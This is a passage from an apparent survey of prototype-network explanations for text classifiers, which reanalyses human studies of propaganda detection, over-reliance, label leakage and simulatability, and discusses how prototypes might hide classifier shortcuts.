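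An explanation can be faithful even if the correlation is low. If ProtoryNet did place the Starbucks sentence next to the one about veils, showing that match accurately reports what the model did, and an odd match may alert an auditor to a problem. A displayed sentence can also be useful without seeming similar. For example, Das and colleagues tested whether ProtoTEx's sentences help people recognise propaganda. But readers may invent a reason for the match, such as a shared subject, that the model did not use.

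Newer designs may make the matches easier to see. Nareti and colleagues call ProtoSiTex's explanations "human-aligned". They also use the term for prototype networks in general, on the grounds that these reason from examples. But people who reason from examples may still not find the network's examples relevant.

ProtoSiTex has two features that could improve agreement. It splits sentences at commas and similar punctuation, so "The view was breathtaking, but the staff was rude" becomes two pieces that it can match separately. On hotel reviews, it also learns from labels for each piece's subject. This should make it treat pieces on the same subject as similar, which is closer to how people compare texts than similarity learned from sentiment alone.

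A survey of ProtoSiTex would have to account for the summaries that Gemini writes for its prototypes. People might agree that a complaint about a rude receptionist matches a summary such as "unfriendly staff", even if the training fragments behind it mixed complaints about staff, noise and parking. Researchers could show the summary to some participants and the original fragments to others to test whether people agree with the network's matches or only with Gemini's description of them.

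## Do prototypes help people recognise propaganda?

A displayed sentence might help a reader judge a text even if the reader can't see why the network matched the two. Das and colleagues tested this with ProtoTEx, which labels sentences from news articles as propaganda or not. They recruited workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded anyone who failed an attention check. They report in their abstract that prototype explanations help non-experts recognise propaganda, but their results support this only for a classifier that is accurate enough.

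### Twenty sentences and 540 responses

Das and colleagues collected 540 responses on 20 test sentences. Ten sentences contained propaganda and ten did not, and ProtoTEx had mislabelled half of each group. Participants first read definitions and examples of four propaganda techniques: appeal to authority, exaggeration or minimisation, loaded language, and doubt. To keep them from trusting the model too much, the researchers warned them that it was wrong half the time.

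The explanation for each sentence consisted of five training sentences, one for each of the top five prototypes. In an example from the paper, the input says a scandal about the American politician Al Franken started a "feeding frenzy". One of the training sentences shown with it calls an investigation a "witch hunt", and another insinuates that the FBI is hiding something. Participants had to notice the loaded phrases for themselves, because the study did not highlight them.

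In the first task, participants said whether the input contained propaganda, on a scale from "definitely" to "definitely not", with "I have no idea" as a fifth option. They were right 59 per cent of the time with no explanation, and 44 per cent of the time with five random training sentences. With ProtoTEx's sentences, their accuracy depended on whether the model had labelled the input correctly. When the model was wrong, participants were right 38 per cent of the time, or 26 per cent if they also saw its prediction. When the model was right, participants who saw its prediction were right 84 per cent of the time.

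Das and colleagues also report results for a model that is right 50 or 75 per cent of the time. They simulated these accuracy levels by drawing subsets of the responses they had collected, so the 75 per cent level has three responses to correctly labelled sentences for every response to a mislabelled one. At 75 per cent, participants who saw the prediction and the prototypes were right 67 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent, participants did worse with prototypes than with no explanation.

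The 50 per cent level matters most because it is the only one that participants experienced. At the other levels, the simulation assumes that people would treat a nearly perfect model as they treated one that often made mistakes. In practice, they might learn to trust the better model more, which would raise their accuracy above 84 per cent.

The random sentences are also a poor comparison. They made people 15 points less accurate than no explanation, so beating them doesn't show that prototypes are useful. About 35 per cent of the sentences in the dataset contain propaganda, so a random set of five would include fewer than two on average. By contrast, at least four of ProtoTEx's five sentences represent propaganda prototypes. Five random propaganda sentences would have been a better control, because they would have shown whether it matters which propaganda people see.

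### How accurate must the classifier be?

Das and colleagues don't calculate the accuracy at which their explanations begin to help, but their figures allow an estimate. Participants who saw the prediction and the prototypes were right about 26 per cent of the sentences that the model got wrong and 84 per cent of those that it got right. If the model is right on a share m of sentences, a straight line between these results gives the assisted person's accuracy in per cent:

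26 × (1 − m) + 84 × m = 26 + 58m

The assisted person's accuracy equals the unassisted 59 per cent when the model's accuracy, m, is 33/58, or about 57 per cent. The model is more accurate than the assisted person when m is above 26/42, or about 62 per cent.

| Model alone (%) | Person alone (%) | Person with prediction and prototypes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 26 |
| 50 | 59 | 55 (estimate) |
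| 57 | 59 | 59 (estimate) |
| 62 | 59 | 62 (estimate) |
| 75 | 59 | 67 |
| 79 | 59 | 72 (estimate) |
| 100 | 59 | 84 |

When the model's accuracy is between 57 and 62 per cent, the assisted person does better than either the model or the person alone, but never by much more than one percentage point. This range may not exist, because the reported result at 75 per cent is 67, while the straight line predicts 69.5. On a line from 26 through 67, the assisted person starts to do better than the person alone only at 60 per cent, where the model is already more accurate than the assisted person.

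ProtoTEx's real accuracy is well above this range. Its F1 scores of 0.64 for propaganda and 0.85 for other sentences imply that it labels about 79 per cent of test sentences correctly. An assisted person would then be right about 72 per cent of the time, 13 points better than without help but 7 points worse than someone who copied the model's label. The 13-point gain is considerable for readers who want to make up their own minds, but a news site that only wants accurate labels would do better using the model's labels directly.

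These estimates assume that the 20 sentences are typical, which they aren't. In the full test set, about three quarters of the sentences ProtoTEx labels correctly contain no propaganda, compared with half in the study. If prototypes help more with one kind of sentence than the other, the benefit on real news would be different.

They also assume that unaided people are right 59 per cent of the time, whether or not the model labels the sentence correctly. Sentences that mislead a classifier may well be harder for people too. If unaided participants judged 70 per cent of the correctly labelled sentences correctly and 48 per cent of the mislabelled ones, which still averages 59, people would start to benefit at a model accuracy of about 61 per cent instead of 57.

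### Following a wrong prediction

Over-reliance means following a system's advice when it is wrong. Participants who saw a wrong prediction with its prototypes were right only 26 per cent of the time, well below chance. Up to 74 per cent of their answers agreed with the wrong label, compared with 84 per cent agreement when the label was right. The difference of about 10 points measures how well they could tell good predictions from bad ones. Leaving aside "no idea" answers, the judgements of people with no explanation matched the model's labels 18 points more often when the labels were right than when they were wrong.

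We can't tell from the study how much of this over-reliance came from the prototypes, because no group saw the prediction without them. Lai and Tan (2018) included such a group in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to distinguish genuine hotel reviews from invented ones, with help from a simple word-based classifier that was right 87 per cent of the time. The examples used as explanations were the genuine review and the invented review from the training data that were most similar to the one being judged.

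| Shown with the review | Participants' accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1 |
| Predicted label | 61.9 |
| Predicted label and two similar reviews | 69.7 |
| Predicted label and highlighted words | 72.5 |
| Predicted label and the model's accuracy | 74.6 |

The similar reviews produced no statistically significant improvement in accuracy without the label, but with it they raised accuracy by almost eight points and made participants follow the label more often. When a model is right 87 per cent of the time, anything that persuades people to follow the model will usually raise their accuracy, even if it gives them no useful information.

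Highlighting words at random also made people follow the label more often. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reanalysed these data and estimated that similar reviews improved accuracy by 8 percentage points (confidence interval 4 to 11), random highlighting by 7 (3 to 10) and real highlighting by 10. The intervals for similar reviews and random highlighting overlap almost entirely, so persuasion alone could account for much of the examples' benefit. The survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) similarly reports that example-based explanations often made people rely more on predictions, including incorrect ones.

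Warning people that a model makes errors may not stop them from relying on it. In Lai and Tan's study, participants who were told that the model was about 50 per cent accurate followed it more than those who were told nothing about its accuracy. The effect disappeared when the researchers added that the model was correct 5 out of 10 times. The warning in the propaganda study may therefore have been less effective than Das and colleagues intended, depending on how they worded it.

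Over-reliance also doesn't mean that an explanation is unfaithful. If ProtoTEx mislabels a sentence because it contains an angry phrase, a faithful explanation would show other sentences with angry phrases. A reader might find these examples convincing and repeat the model's mistake.

Participants probably did not see the model's real reasons, though. Das and colleagues presented the five sentences as the evidence the model had consulted, but ProtoTEx ranks its prototypes by closeness alone. In *Bridging the Faithfulness Gap in Prototypical Models*, Koulogeorge, Xie and colleagues (2025) call its explanations unfaithful for this reason. They also found that every prototype vector was some distance from its displayed text, both in ProtoTEx and in proto-lm, which three of the four researchers had helped to build.

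They propose ranking prototypes by contribution, allowing only positive weights, and replacing each vector with the embedding of its displayed text. These changes lowered ProtoTEx's accuracy by an average of 2.94 percentage points across several encoders and language tasks. By the straight-line estimate above, a loss of that size would lower an assisted reader's score by about 1.7 points. Better-chosen sentences might offset this, but testing that would require repeating the experiment with people.

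### Predicting the classifier's label

In the second task, participants predicted how ProtoTEx would label the input. They saw either the five sentences ProtoTEx displayed or five random training sentences, and answered on the same scale as before.

| | ProtoTEx's sentences | Random sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prediction | 50% | 43.3% |
| Unable to answer | 8% | 23.3% |
| Correct among those who answered | 54% | 56% |

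Das and colleagues conclude from the first row that the explanations help people predict the model. The last row, calculated from the other two, suggests that the explanations only made people more willing to answer, because those who did answer were right about equally often with either kind of sentence.

Das and colleagues put random guessing at 40 per cent, since two of the five options count as correct for any sentence. But someone who never chose "I have no idea" and guessed between the two labels would be right half the time, which matches the result with prototypes. The difference between the groups may also be due to chance. The published percentages fit groups of 60 responses, where 50 and 43.3 per cent differ by only four answers.

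When participants saw ProtoTEx's sentences, they correctly predicted the model's label 57 per cent of the time when that label was right and 43 per cent when it was wrong. They could have produced almost the same pattern by ignoring the explanation, judging the input themselves and assuming that the model would agree. Unaided participants in the first task judged 59 per cent of sentences correctly. At that accuracy, people using this approach would predict about 59 per cent of the model's correct labels and 41 per cent of its wrong ones.

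The choice of sentences may have contributed to the poor result, since nearly all the displayed sentences represent propaganda prototypes, whichever label the model assigns. A participant who expected the label to match most of them would answer "propaganda" every time and be right for half of the inputs.

Das and colleagues call the evaluation a pilot in their conclusion. They write that 540 responses far exceed the 70 needed for sufficient statistical power, but many of those responses concern the same sentence. The 26 per cent figure comes from ten mislabelled sentences, so replacing one of them could change it by up to ten percentage points. A larger study would need many more sentences as well as more people.

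### Examples that reveal the model's mistakes

Showing examples doesn't always lead to over-reliance. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to make predictions while thinking aloud. Half guessed people's professions from online biographies, and half guessed incomes from personal data. The explanation consisted of the two most similar training examples, each with its true label and the model's label.

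On biographies, participants were right 60.0 per cent of the time on their own and 71.2 per cent with the examples. The model was right on 62.5 per cent of the biographies they saw. When the model was wrong, highlighted words significantly reduced participants' accuracy, but the examples did not.

Participants' comments suggest why. When they saw that the model had misclassified both similar biographies, they concluded that it was unreliable for this kind of text. In 15 cases, a participant who had answered correctly on their own rejected a wrong prediction, and in 7 of these the model had also been wrong about both examples. The model had been wrong about both examples in only one of the five cases where a participant gave up a correct answer.

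The study was small, and most participants had experience with machine learning. Chen and colleagues call their statistical analysis exploratory and acknowledge that thinking aloud may have made people consider the explanations more carefully than usual. Still, the study suggests that prototype explanations could be improved by showing how the classifier labelled the training examples alongside their text.

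Adding this information to the sentences ProtoTEx displays might not be enough. ProtoTEx has one sentence per prototype, so it draws on the same 20 sentences for every input. These lie close to their prototypes, where the classifier is probably right most of the time. The training sentences nearest to the input are more likely to show that the classifier does badly on similar texts. A display could include both the prototype sentences, to explain the decision, and the input's nearest neighbours, to help readers decide whether to trust it.

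The choice of neighbours matters too. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) compares the nearest training examples with examples chosen to represent their class. With the representative ones, non-experts were quicker, and they rated wrong predictions as less correct on average (2.49 instead of 2.83) and right predictions about the same (4.33 and 4.35). Prototypes are also meant to represent their class, so they may have an advantage that the propaganda study was too small to detect.

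### Written explanations and evidence

No one seems to have repeated the propaganda study with another prototype network. *Robust and Explainable Identification of Logical Fallacies in Natural Language Arguments* (2022) adapts ProtoTEx to recognise bad arguments, but newer propaganda detectors often give written explanations instead. For example, *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (2026) presents a system that generates written reasoning before it outputs a label. This reasoning can name the suspicious phrase and the propaganda technique, which readers have to work out for themselves from the sentences ProtoTEx shows.

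Written explanations can cause over-reliance as well. In an experiment with 308 people, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025) found that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, 2026) gave people difficult science and mathematics problems along with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Their results imply that participants accepted about 53 per cent of the wrong answers when given no explanation, 58 per cent when given an argument for the answer, and 47 per cent when given arguments for and against it. With 25 people in each group, these differences amount to only five or six answers.

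*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), an earlier fact-checking experiment with 80 crowd workers, also found that showing arguments for both sides reduced over-reliance, although people did no better than with a search engine. A prototype network could similarly show the closest prototypes for each label. To do this, ProtoTEx would need more than one prototype for sentences without propaganda. However, the two-sided examples in Lai and Tan's study still made people follow the model more.

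Evidence that readers can check may be more useful. Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on incorrect answers when these came with sources. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, people followed wrong advice no more often when explanations picked out relevant evidence than when there was no explanation. A displayed training sentence is a different kind of evidence, because it can show that a phrase resembles known propaganda but not whether the claim in the new sentence is true or exaggerated.

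Das and colleagues also suggest that seeing similar examples helps people develop a feeling for the language of propaganda, but they did not test whether participants became better at judging new sentences without help. Hoferer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Yet Ephemeral Propaganda Defense*, ran such a test with about 500 people and a browser tool that highlights possible propaganda. The tool gave some groups explanations by GPT-4o and others background information. People who used it scored higher on a critical-thinking questionnaire and felt more aware of propaganda, but they were not significantly better at identifying propagandistic statements. Their critical-thinking scores fell back as soon as they read an article without the tool. Examples might teach people more than explanations do, since readers have to find the pattern themselves, but only a later test on new sentences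 could show this.

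## Can people predict a sentiment classifier from its prototypes?

The sentences ProtoTEx displayed barely helped people predict its labels, if at all. Two other experiments gave people a similar task with film reviews, and their results seem to conflict. Hase and Bansal found that prototypes helped people predict how a classifier would label an edited text, but not a new one. Xie and colleagues report that people shown proto-lm's prototypes predicted its output 90 per cent of the time. Most of the conflict disappears when we compare each result with how well people could have done without understanding the classifier.

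### Four controls

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The students gave 2,166 responses in 39 sessions. Some sessions used short film reviews, which a network labels positive or negative. Others used census records, from which a network predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Each session tested one of five kinds of explanation: prototypes, LIME, two other methods, or a combination of all four.

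In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the network's predictions and then predicted its output for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations, and repeated their predictions for the same new inputs. In the counterfactual test, students saw an input, its true label and the network's prediction, and predicted the network's output for an edited version of the input. They then repeated the task with an explanation of the original prediction.

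Hase and Bansal never showed students an explanation of the prediction they had to guess, which matters because many explanations contain the answer. LIME, for example, displays an estimate of the network's output, so anyone who sees its explanation for the test input can read the answer there.

Each student's accuracy was measured before and after the explanations were added. Without the first measurement, we couldn't distinguish between what people learned from the explanations and what they could have worked out from the examples alone.

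The third control was to balance both tests. In the forward test, the network was right about half of the inputs, so a student who recognised the sentiment of every review would have scored only 50 per cent. In the counterfactual test, half of the edits changed the prediction, so a student who always answered "same as before" would also have scored 50 per cent.

Finally, students had to answer every question. If people can skip the difficult ones, as they could in ProtoTEx's prediction task, an explanation that covers only a few easy cases looks better than it is.

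### Better with edited inputs than with new ones

The prototype network had 40 prototypes per class for reviews and 20 for census records, and it labelled 80.6 per cent of reviews correctly. These are the changes in students' accuracy after they saw its explanations, with intervals calculated from the published margins of error:

| Responses | Change (points) | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
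| Counterfactual test, reviews and census records | +9.53 | 0.98 to 18.08 | .032 |
| Forward test, reviews and census records | −2.64 | −12.23 to 6.95 | .566 |
| Reviews, both tests | +3.68 | −5.99 to 13.35 | .421 |
| Census records, both tests | +1.68 | −8.39 to 11.75 | .711 |

The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the explanations had no effect. Only the counterfactual result has a p-value below the usual threshold of .05. Hase and Bansal conclude that prototypes improve counterfactual prediction for both kinds of data, but they pool the two and don't report the counterfactual result for reviews alone, which matters most here.

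The pooled result is also fragile. Hase and Bansal made ten comparisons, five kinds of explanation in each of two tests, and don't mention correcting for multiple comparisons. If the comparisons were independent and no explanation had any effect, the chance of at least one p-value of .032 or lower would still be 28 per cent. The result is based on 192 responses, which could have come from as few as six sessions.

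Practice may account for some of the gain. Students answered every counterfactual question twice, and their accuracy rose with all five kinds of explanation. The other four gains averaged 5.2 points, only about 4.3 points less than the gain with prototypes. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but no group repeated the questions without explanations. However, students also repeated the forward test, and the average change across the five kinds of explanation was close to zero, which is evidence against a practice effect.

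Students may not have improved in the forward test because they had seen too few of the prototypes. The network classifies a review by its single closest prototype, and each explanation showed only that one. After 16 explained reviews, a student had seen at most 16 of the 80 prototypes, so a new review could easily match one they hadn't seen. Students also couldn't look back at the examples while predicting, and some said they had trouble remembering what they had learned. The test would be fairer with a network that has ten prototypes, such as Proto-Trex, because people could study all of them.

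Even if the counterfactual gain is real, the prototype sentence may not have caused it. Students also saw the score of the predicted class and up to six words with importance scores, which measured how much the similarity to the prototype fell without each word. Students might be able to predict the effect of an edit from these scores alone. If "funny" has a high importance score and the edit keeps that word, the classifier's prediction will probably stay the same, whatever the prototype is. A low class score may also indicate that a small edit could change the label. Hase and Bansal did not test the effect of the prototype sentence separately.

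### One success and one failure

In one example from Hase and Bansal, students were better at predicting how an edit to a review would affect the network's label when they had explanations. The network had labelled the original review, "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", positive. The edited version was "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". The explanation included a prototype that says a film "isn't a great movie, but it's a perfectly acceptable widget", and it marked "but" and "funny" as the important words.

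A student could infer that the network responds to reviews that criticise a film and then partly excuse it. The edited version also does this and keeps both important words, so the label should stay positive, and it did. Across the prototype and LIME groups, correct answers rose from three out of six to five out of six.

In the second example, the network labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive. It labelled the edited version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", negative. The prototype was praise for a first-time director's handling of a screenplay's "sappier elements", and no word was important enough to display. After seeing the explanations, students gave only 7 correct answers out of 13, and no method improved on the first round.

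Students had no way to predict this change from the prototype, which showed that the original review was close to a positive one but not which edit would move it away.

Hase and Bansal generated the edits by replacing words with others that have similar vectors, and they acknowledge that many of the results read unlike any real review. People may be bad at predicting the label of a phrase like "devoid events" simply because they can't tell what it means. Using edits written by people would test whether participants understand how the classifier treats ordinary reviews.

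### Do people know which explanations help them?

Asking people whether an explanation is good would be much easier than testing whether it helps them predict the classifier's output. Hase and Bansal had students rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". They then checked whether students who rated an explanation higher were more likely to correctly predict the system's output on the edited input.

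Hase and Bansal found no evidence that explanations with higher ratings help people predict the classifier more accurately. For reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. This range includes both zero and a modest benefit, and they say they have not ruled out a relationship.

Average ratings also don't match the gains in accuracy. For reviews, LIME received the highest rating, 4.78, but improved accuracy by only 0.99 points. Prototypes received the lowest rating of the five methods for census records, 4.20, although they produced the largest gain in the counterfactual test.

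More recent experiments have found similar results. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions after seeing its answer to a related question. When people also saw GPT-4's written explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, about 14 more correct answers in 700.

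Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, invented a classifier for artificial line graphs so that people could not use their own knowledge to predict its decisions. They asked 200 people to predict the decisions from highlighted regions. The highlights overlapped with the region that determined the decision by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent, depending on the group. People predicted less accurately at 70 and 55 per cent than at 100. Their ratings correlated with their accuracy only in the group with fully correct explanations.

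Some participants in that study predicted the classifier's decisions well but described the wrong pattern when asked what it used. Correct predictions therefore don't prove understanding either, as with the exclamation-mark network in the first section.

In *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification*, Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro (2022) suggest training automatic metrics on human judgements of explanations to avoid repeating expensive experiments. But a metric trained on ratings might predict which prototypes people like and reveal little about which ones help them.

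### Ninety per cent agreement with proto-lm

Xie and colleagues used 50 examples each from SST-2 (film reviews) and QNLI (questions and possible answers), with three Mechanical Turk workers per example. Workers saw the five prototypes most similar to the text, five random prototypes, or words highlighted by one of three other methods. The table gives the percentage of the model's outputs that they reproduced:

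| Explanation | SST-2 (%) | QNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| proto-lm's prototypes | 90.0 | 92.0 |
| LIME | 87.3 | 90.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 84.7 | 84.3 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 78.0 | 88.0 |
| Random prototypes | 42.3 | 48.7 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that proto-lm's explanations help people reproduce its decisions better than the other methods do. But workers could do well without learning anything about the model. The sample form for SST-2 shows a review containing the words "could easily be called the best korean film of 2002". Below it are five matched reviews, all positive and each printed with its sentiment. Workers then have to answer whether the model's decision was positive or negative.

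A worker could answer by copying the printed labels without reading the reviews. This is label leakage, where an explanation reveals the output people are supposed to predict. Leakage is hard to avoid with prototypes because the closest ones usually belong to the predicted class. Hiding the labels would not help much, since "utterly absorbing", one of the five matched reviews, is obviously positive. The sentiment scores in ProtoryNet's error-diagnosis task similarly revealed answers.

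A worker could also match the model by ignoring the prototypes and judging the review directly. Xie and colleagues used their most accurate SST-2 model, which labelled 97.0 per cent of texts correctly. If a worker judged 92 per cent of film reviews correctly and made mistakes unrelated to the model's, both would be right on 89.24 per cent of reviews (0.92 × 0.97) and both wrong on 0.24 per cent (0.08 × 0.03). The worker would therefore match the model on about 89.5 per cent of reviews, almost exactly the reported result.

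Balancing right and wrong outputs removes the benefit of judging the text, but not the benefit of copying the labels. This table shows how each strategy would score if people judged every text correctly and the displayed labels always matched the output:

| Test | Judging the text (%) | Copying the labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model right 97% of the time, test text explained | 97 | 100 |
| Model right half the time, test text explained | 50 | 100 |
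| Model right half the time, test text not explained | 50 | Impossible |

Xie and colleagues' experiment matches the first row, and Hase and Bansal's forward test matches the last, so a score of 90 per cent in Xie and colleagues' study can be weaker evidence than a gain of a few points in Hase and Bansal's.

As in the propaganda study, random examples are a poor baseline. Workers who saw them reproduced only 42.3 per cent of SST-2 outputs, which is below chance. The examples' labels probably misled them. In a sample form, three of the five random reviews are negative, although the review being classified praises a "superb performance". Xie and colleagues also tested workers without explanations, which is a better baseline, but drew their conclusion from the comparison with random prototypes.

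The lead over LIME is also small, at 2.7 points on SST-2 (90.0 against 87.3 per cent) and 1.7 points on QNLI. With 150 judgements per method, the SST-2 lead amounts to four judgements. Some of the other percentages, including 42.3, are impossible with 150 judgements but would fit 300, which would make the lead eight. Even if all 150 judgements were independent, the 95 per cent interval for the SST-2 difference would run from about −4 to +10 points. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because three workers judged each text.

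The sample forms also differ in their questions. Workers are asked for the model's decision on the form with prototypes, but for the sentiment of the review on the form for LIME and the two gradient methods. Workers in the LIME and gradient groups may therefore never have tried to predict the model's decision. If so, the comparison partly measures how often people's own judgement of a review agrees with an accurate classifier.

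In Xie and colleagues' study, workers judged the texts slightly less accurately when they saw the model's output along with the prototypes, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Xie and colleagues suggest that workers copied the model's mistakes. But a model with 97 per cent accuracy would make only one or two mistakes in 50 reviews, so copying every output would improve most people's accuracy.

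### Language models in place of people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly ask a language model to predict the classifier's outputs instead. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini a description of a classification task and examples of a classifier's predictions with explanations. They then gave it new texts without explanations, to prevent label leakage. They ran 24,560 experimental settings for about seven dollars, but they say that such simulators do not replace studies with people.

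They tested concepts rather than prototypes. A concept here is a direction in the embedding space, and they describe it by listing the words that activate it most strongly. The same procedure could be used for prototype vectors, showing sentences instead of lists of words.

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) repeated and extended these experiments. They found two ways for a simulator to score well without using the explanations. The simpler is to do the classification task itself. They balanced the classifier's right and wrong outputs, so a simulator that always gave the true label would score 0.5. But simulators that were given only the task description and the class names scored above 0.7 on several datasets.

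Half the classifier's outputs are correct, and these can contribute at most 0.5 to a simulator's score. To score 0.7, the simulator must also reproduce at least 40 per cent of the classifier's mistakes. Texts that mislead one language model apparently often mislead another, and people may share some of these mistakes too, for example when a review is sarcastic. Simulators may therefore reproduce mistakes without using the explanations, so every test needs a baseline without them, even when correct and incorrect outputs are balanced.

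Explanations added little to these scores. In a test on biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the concept for dentists with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another used "Scholarship" and "Professor" for a concept that counted against the dentist class. The simulator averaged 0.712 with both. Explanations helped most with emotions that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance. Sorting film reviews into positive and negative, the usual task for text prototype networks, leaves much less room for improvement. On IMDB reviews, the simulators gave the true label nearly every time, whatever they were shown.

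Hiding the class names stops a simulator from doing the task directly, but it rewards explanations that reveal those names. When the classes were called "Class_0" and "Class_1", the explanation that worked best named the real class and gave no information about how the classifier worked. Prototypes would have the same advantage. A simulator that sees "Delicious food and such friendly staff" as a prototype for Class_1 can work out that this is the positive class and then judge the reviews itself, as it could if it were shown any other positive review.

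*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* instead trains a separate model to predict the classifier's outputs and compares that model's performance with and without explanations. It includes explanations at test time, on the grounds that highlighted words add no information to the input. This argument is doubtful even for highlighted words, because highlighting "wonderful" but not "slow" hints at the label. It wouldn't apply to prototypes, since a prototype sentence contains words that are not in the input.

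It is also unclear how well simulators represent people. Hong and Roth's language-model judge gave the same yes-or-no prediction as people only about 60 per cent of the time. Explanations raised the judges' average accuracy by 15 to 32 percentage points, compared with two points for people, but the judges could decline to answer, which counted as wrong. In one comparison using GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning, the weaker judge's accuracy rose from 47.6 to 80.7 per cent overall, but only from 84.3 to 88.2 per cent on the questions it answered. Most of that gain came from answering more often. Hase and Bansal avoided this problem by requiring answers.

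How much explanations help also depends on the task. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) reports that language models' explanations helped people predict the models' news summaries but not their medical suggestions. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares written descriptions of important words with the reasons models give. Neither paper covers prototypes, so they offer no direct evidence about whether showing people a prototype sentence helps them predict a classifier.

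Work on newer prototype explainers has not filled this gap. Wei and colleagues write that ProtoSurE's sentence-level prototypes greatly improve human comprehension compared with highlighted words, but none of their five research questions involves people. Their display would also reveal the label in a simple prediction test, because one prototype is called "Overall positive experience".

Language models could still help researchers choose what to test on people. A language model could try to predict the classifier's outputs twice, once with the prototype sentences the classifier actually displays and once with random training sentences from the same classes. If it predicted equally well both times, the real sentences would have given it no useful information beyond the class. That would be a reason to improve the display before running an expensive study, but it would not prove the prototypes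 useless, because people might notice something the language model missed.

### A fairer test

The counterfactual test suits prototypes best because it already shows people the classifier's original output, so a displayed sentence can't reveal it. If half the edits change the label, someone who always repeats the original output will score only 50 per cent.

In such a test, everyone would see the soup review from the first section and its label, "positive", then predict the label the classifier would give if "kind" were changed to "rude". One group would see nothing else. A second group would also see the sentences displayed for the prototypes that contributed most, and a third would instead see random training sentences from the same classes. If the second group predicted better than the third, that would show that the choice of sentences helped, rather than just the general idea of what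 a positive review looks like. Testing word importances would require a fourth group, so that researchers could separate their effect from that of the sentences.

The edits should be fluent, and the texts should include many that the classifier misclassifies. All three groups should answer every question and state their confidence separately. Afterwards, participants should describe what they think the classifier responds to, since Baer and colleagues found that people can predict well for the wrong reasons.

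A forward test would need a network with few enough prototypes for people to study them all. A control group would study the same number of random sentences with the same labels. Neither group would see explanations for the test texts.

Both tests would have to be much larger than the existing ones. Researchers need about 330 independent responses per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 65 to 75 per cent at the usual significance threshold of .05, and nearly 1,400 per group for a rise from 65 to 70 per cent. Testing the same people with and without explanations can reduce these numbers, but another group must then repeat the questions without explanations to measure the effect of practice. The responses should also cover many more texts than the 20 in the propaganda study.

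## Do prototypes reveal shortcuts and stay the same under harmless edits?

Editing a text can show what a classifier relies on, as well as whether people understand the classifier. If replacing a director's name changes the label the classifier gives a film review, the classifier has probably learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. A harmless edit, such as replacing "waiter" with "server", should not change the label and should change the explanation little, if at all.

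Whether prototypes reveal shortcuts and stay the same under harmless edits depends on what the encoder responds to, because its embedding of a text determines which prototypes are close. Researchers have tested how well text prototype networks keep their predicted labels when the input is edited. No one seems to have measured how often the sentences displayed as prototypes change, or tested whether people can find a shortcut by reading them.

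### How a displayed sentence can hide a shortcut

Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, give the example of the name "Spielberg", which is common in positive film reviews but is not itself praise. Suppose a prototype network has learned this correlation. It labels the invented review "Spielberg's new film is slow and far too long" positive and displays the training sentence "Spielberg directs with warmth, and the cast is superb."

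The displayed sentence contains the shortcut, the director's name, but it also contains "warmth" and "superb", and both it and the review are about films. A reader could reasonably conclude that the network had overlooked the review's complaint or matched the two texts by subject. To find out that the name was responsible, the reader would have to suspect it and try the review with another director's name.

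Several displayed sentences together are more informative than one. If "Spielberg" occurs in 4 per cent of positive training reviews, the chance of finding it in at least three of five random ones is about 1 in 1,700, so three appearances would be suspicious. But readers don't usually know how common a word is in the training data. If the shortcut were a comma or the word "film", it would appear in most displayed sentences whether or not the classifier relied on it.

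The displayed sentence may not contain the shortcut at all. Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, selected Amazon reviews so that every one containing "book" was positive and every one containing "movie" was negative. They then trained a RoBERTa classifier on these reviews and looked at which words had the most similar embeddings:

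| Word | Neighbours before training | Neighbours after training |
|---|---|---|
| movie | film, music, picture | flawed, disappointing, wasted |
| book | store, library, craft | perfect, remarkable, benefited |

Chew and colleagues examined the embeddings of single words in an ordinary classifier and found that, after training, its encoder represented "book" much like a word of praise. If the same happened in a prototype network, a review could lie close to a positive prototype because it contains "book", even though the displayed sentence contains "perfect" and doesn't mention books. They did not observe this effect in prototype networks, so it remains a prediction.

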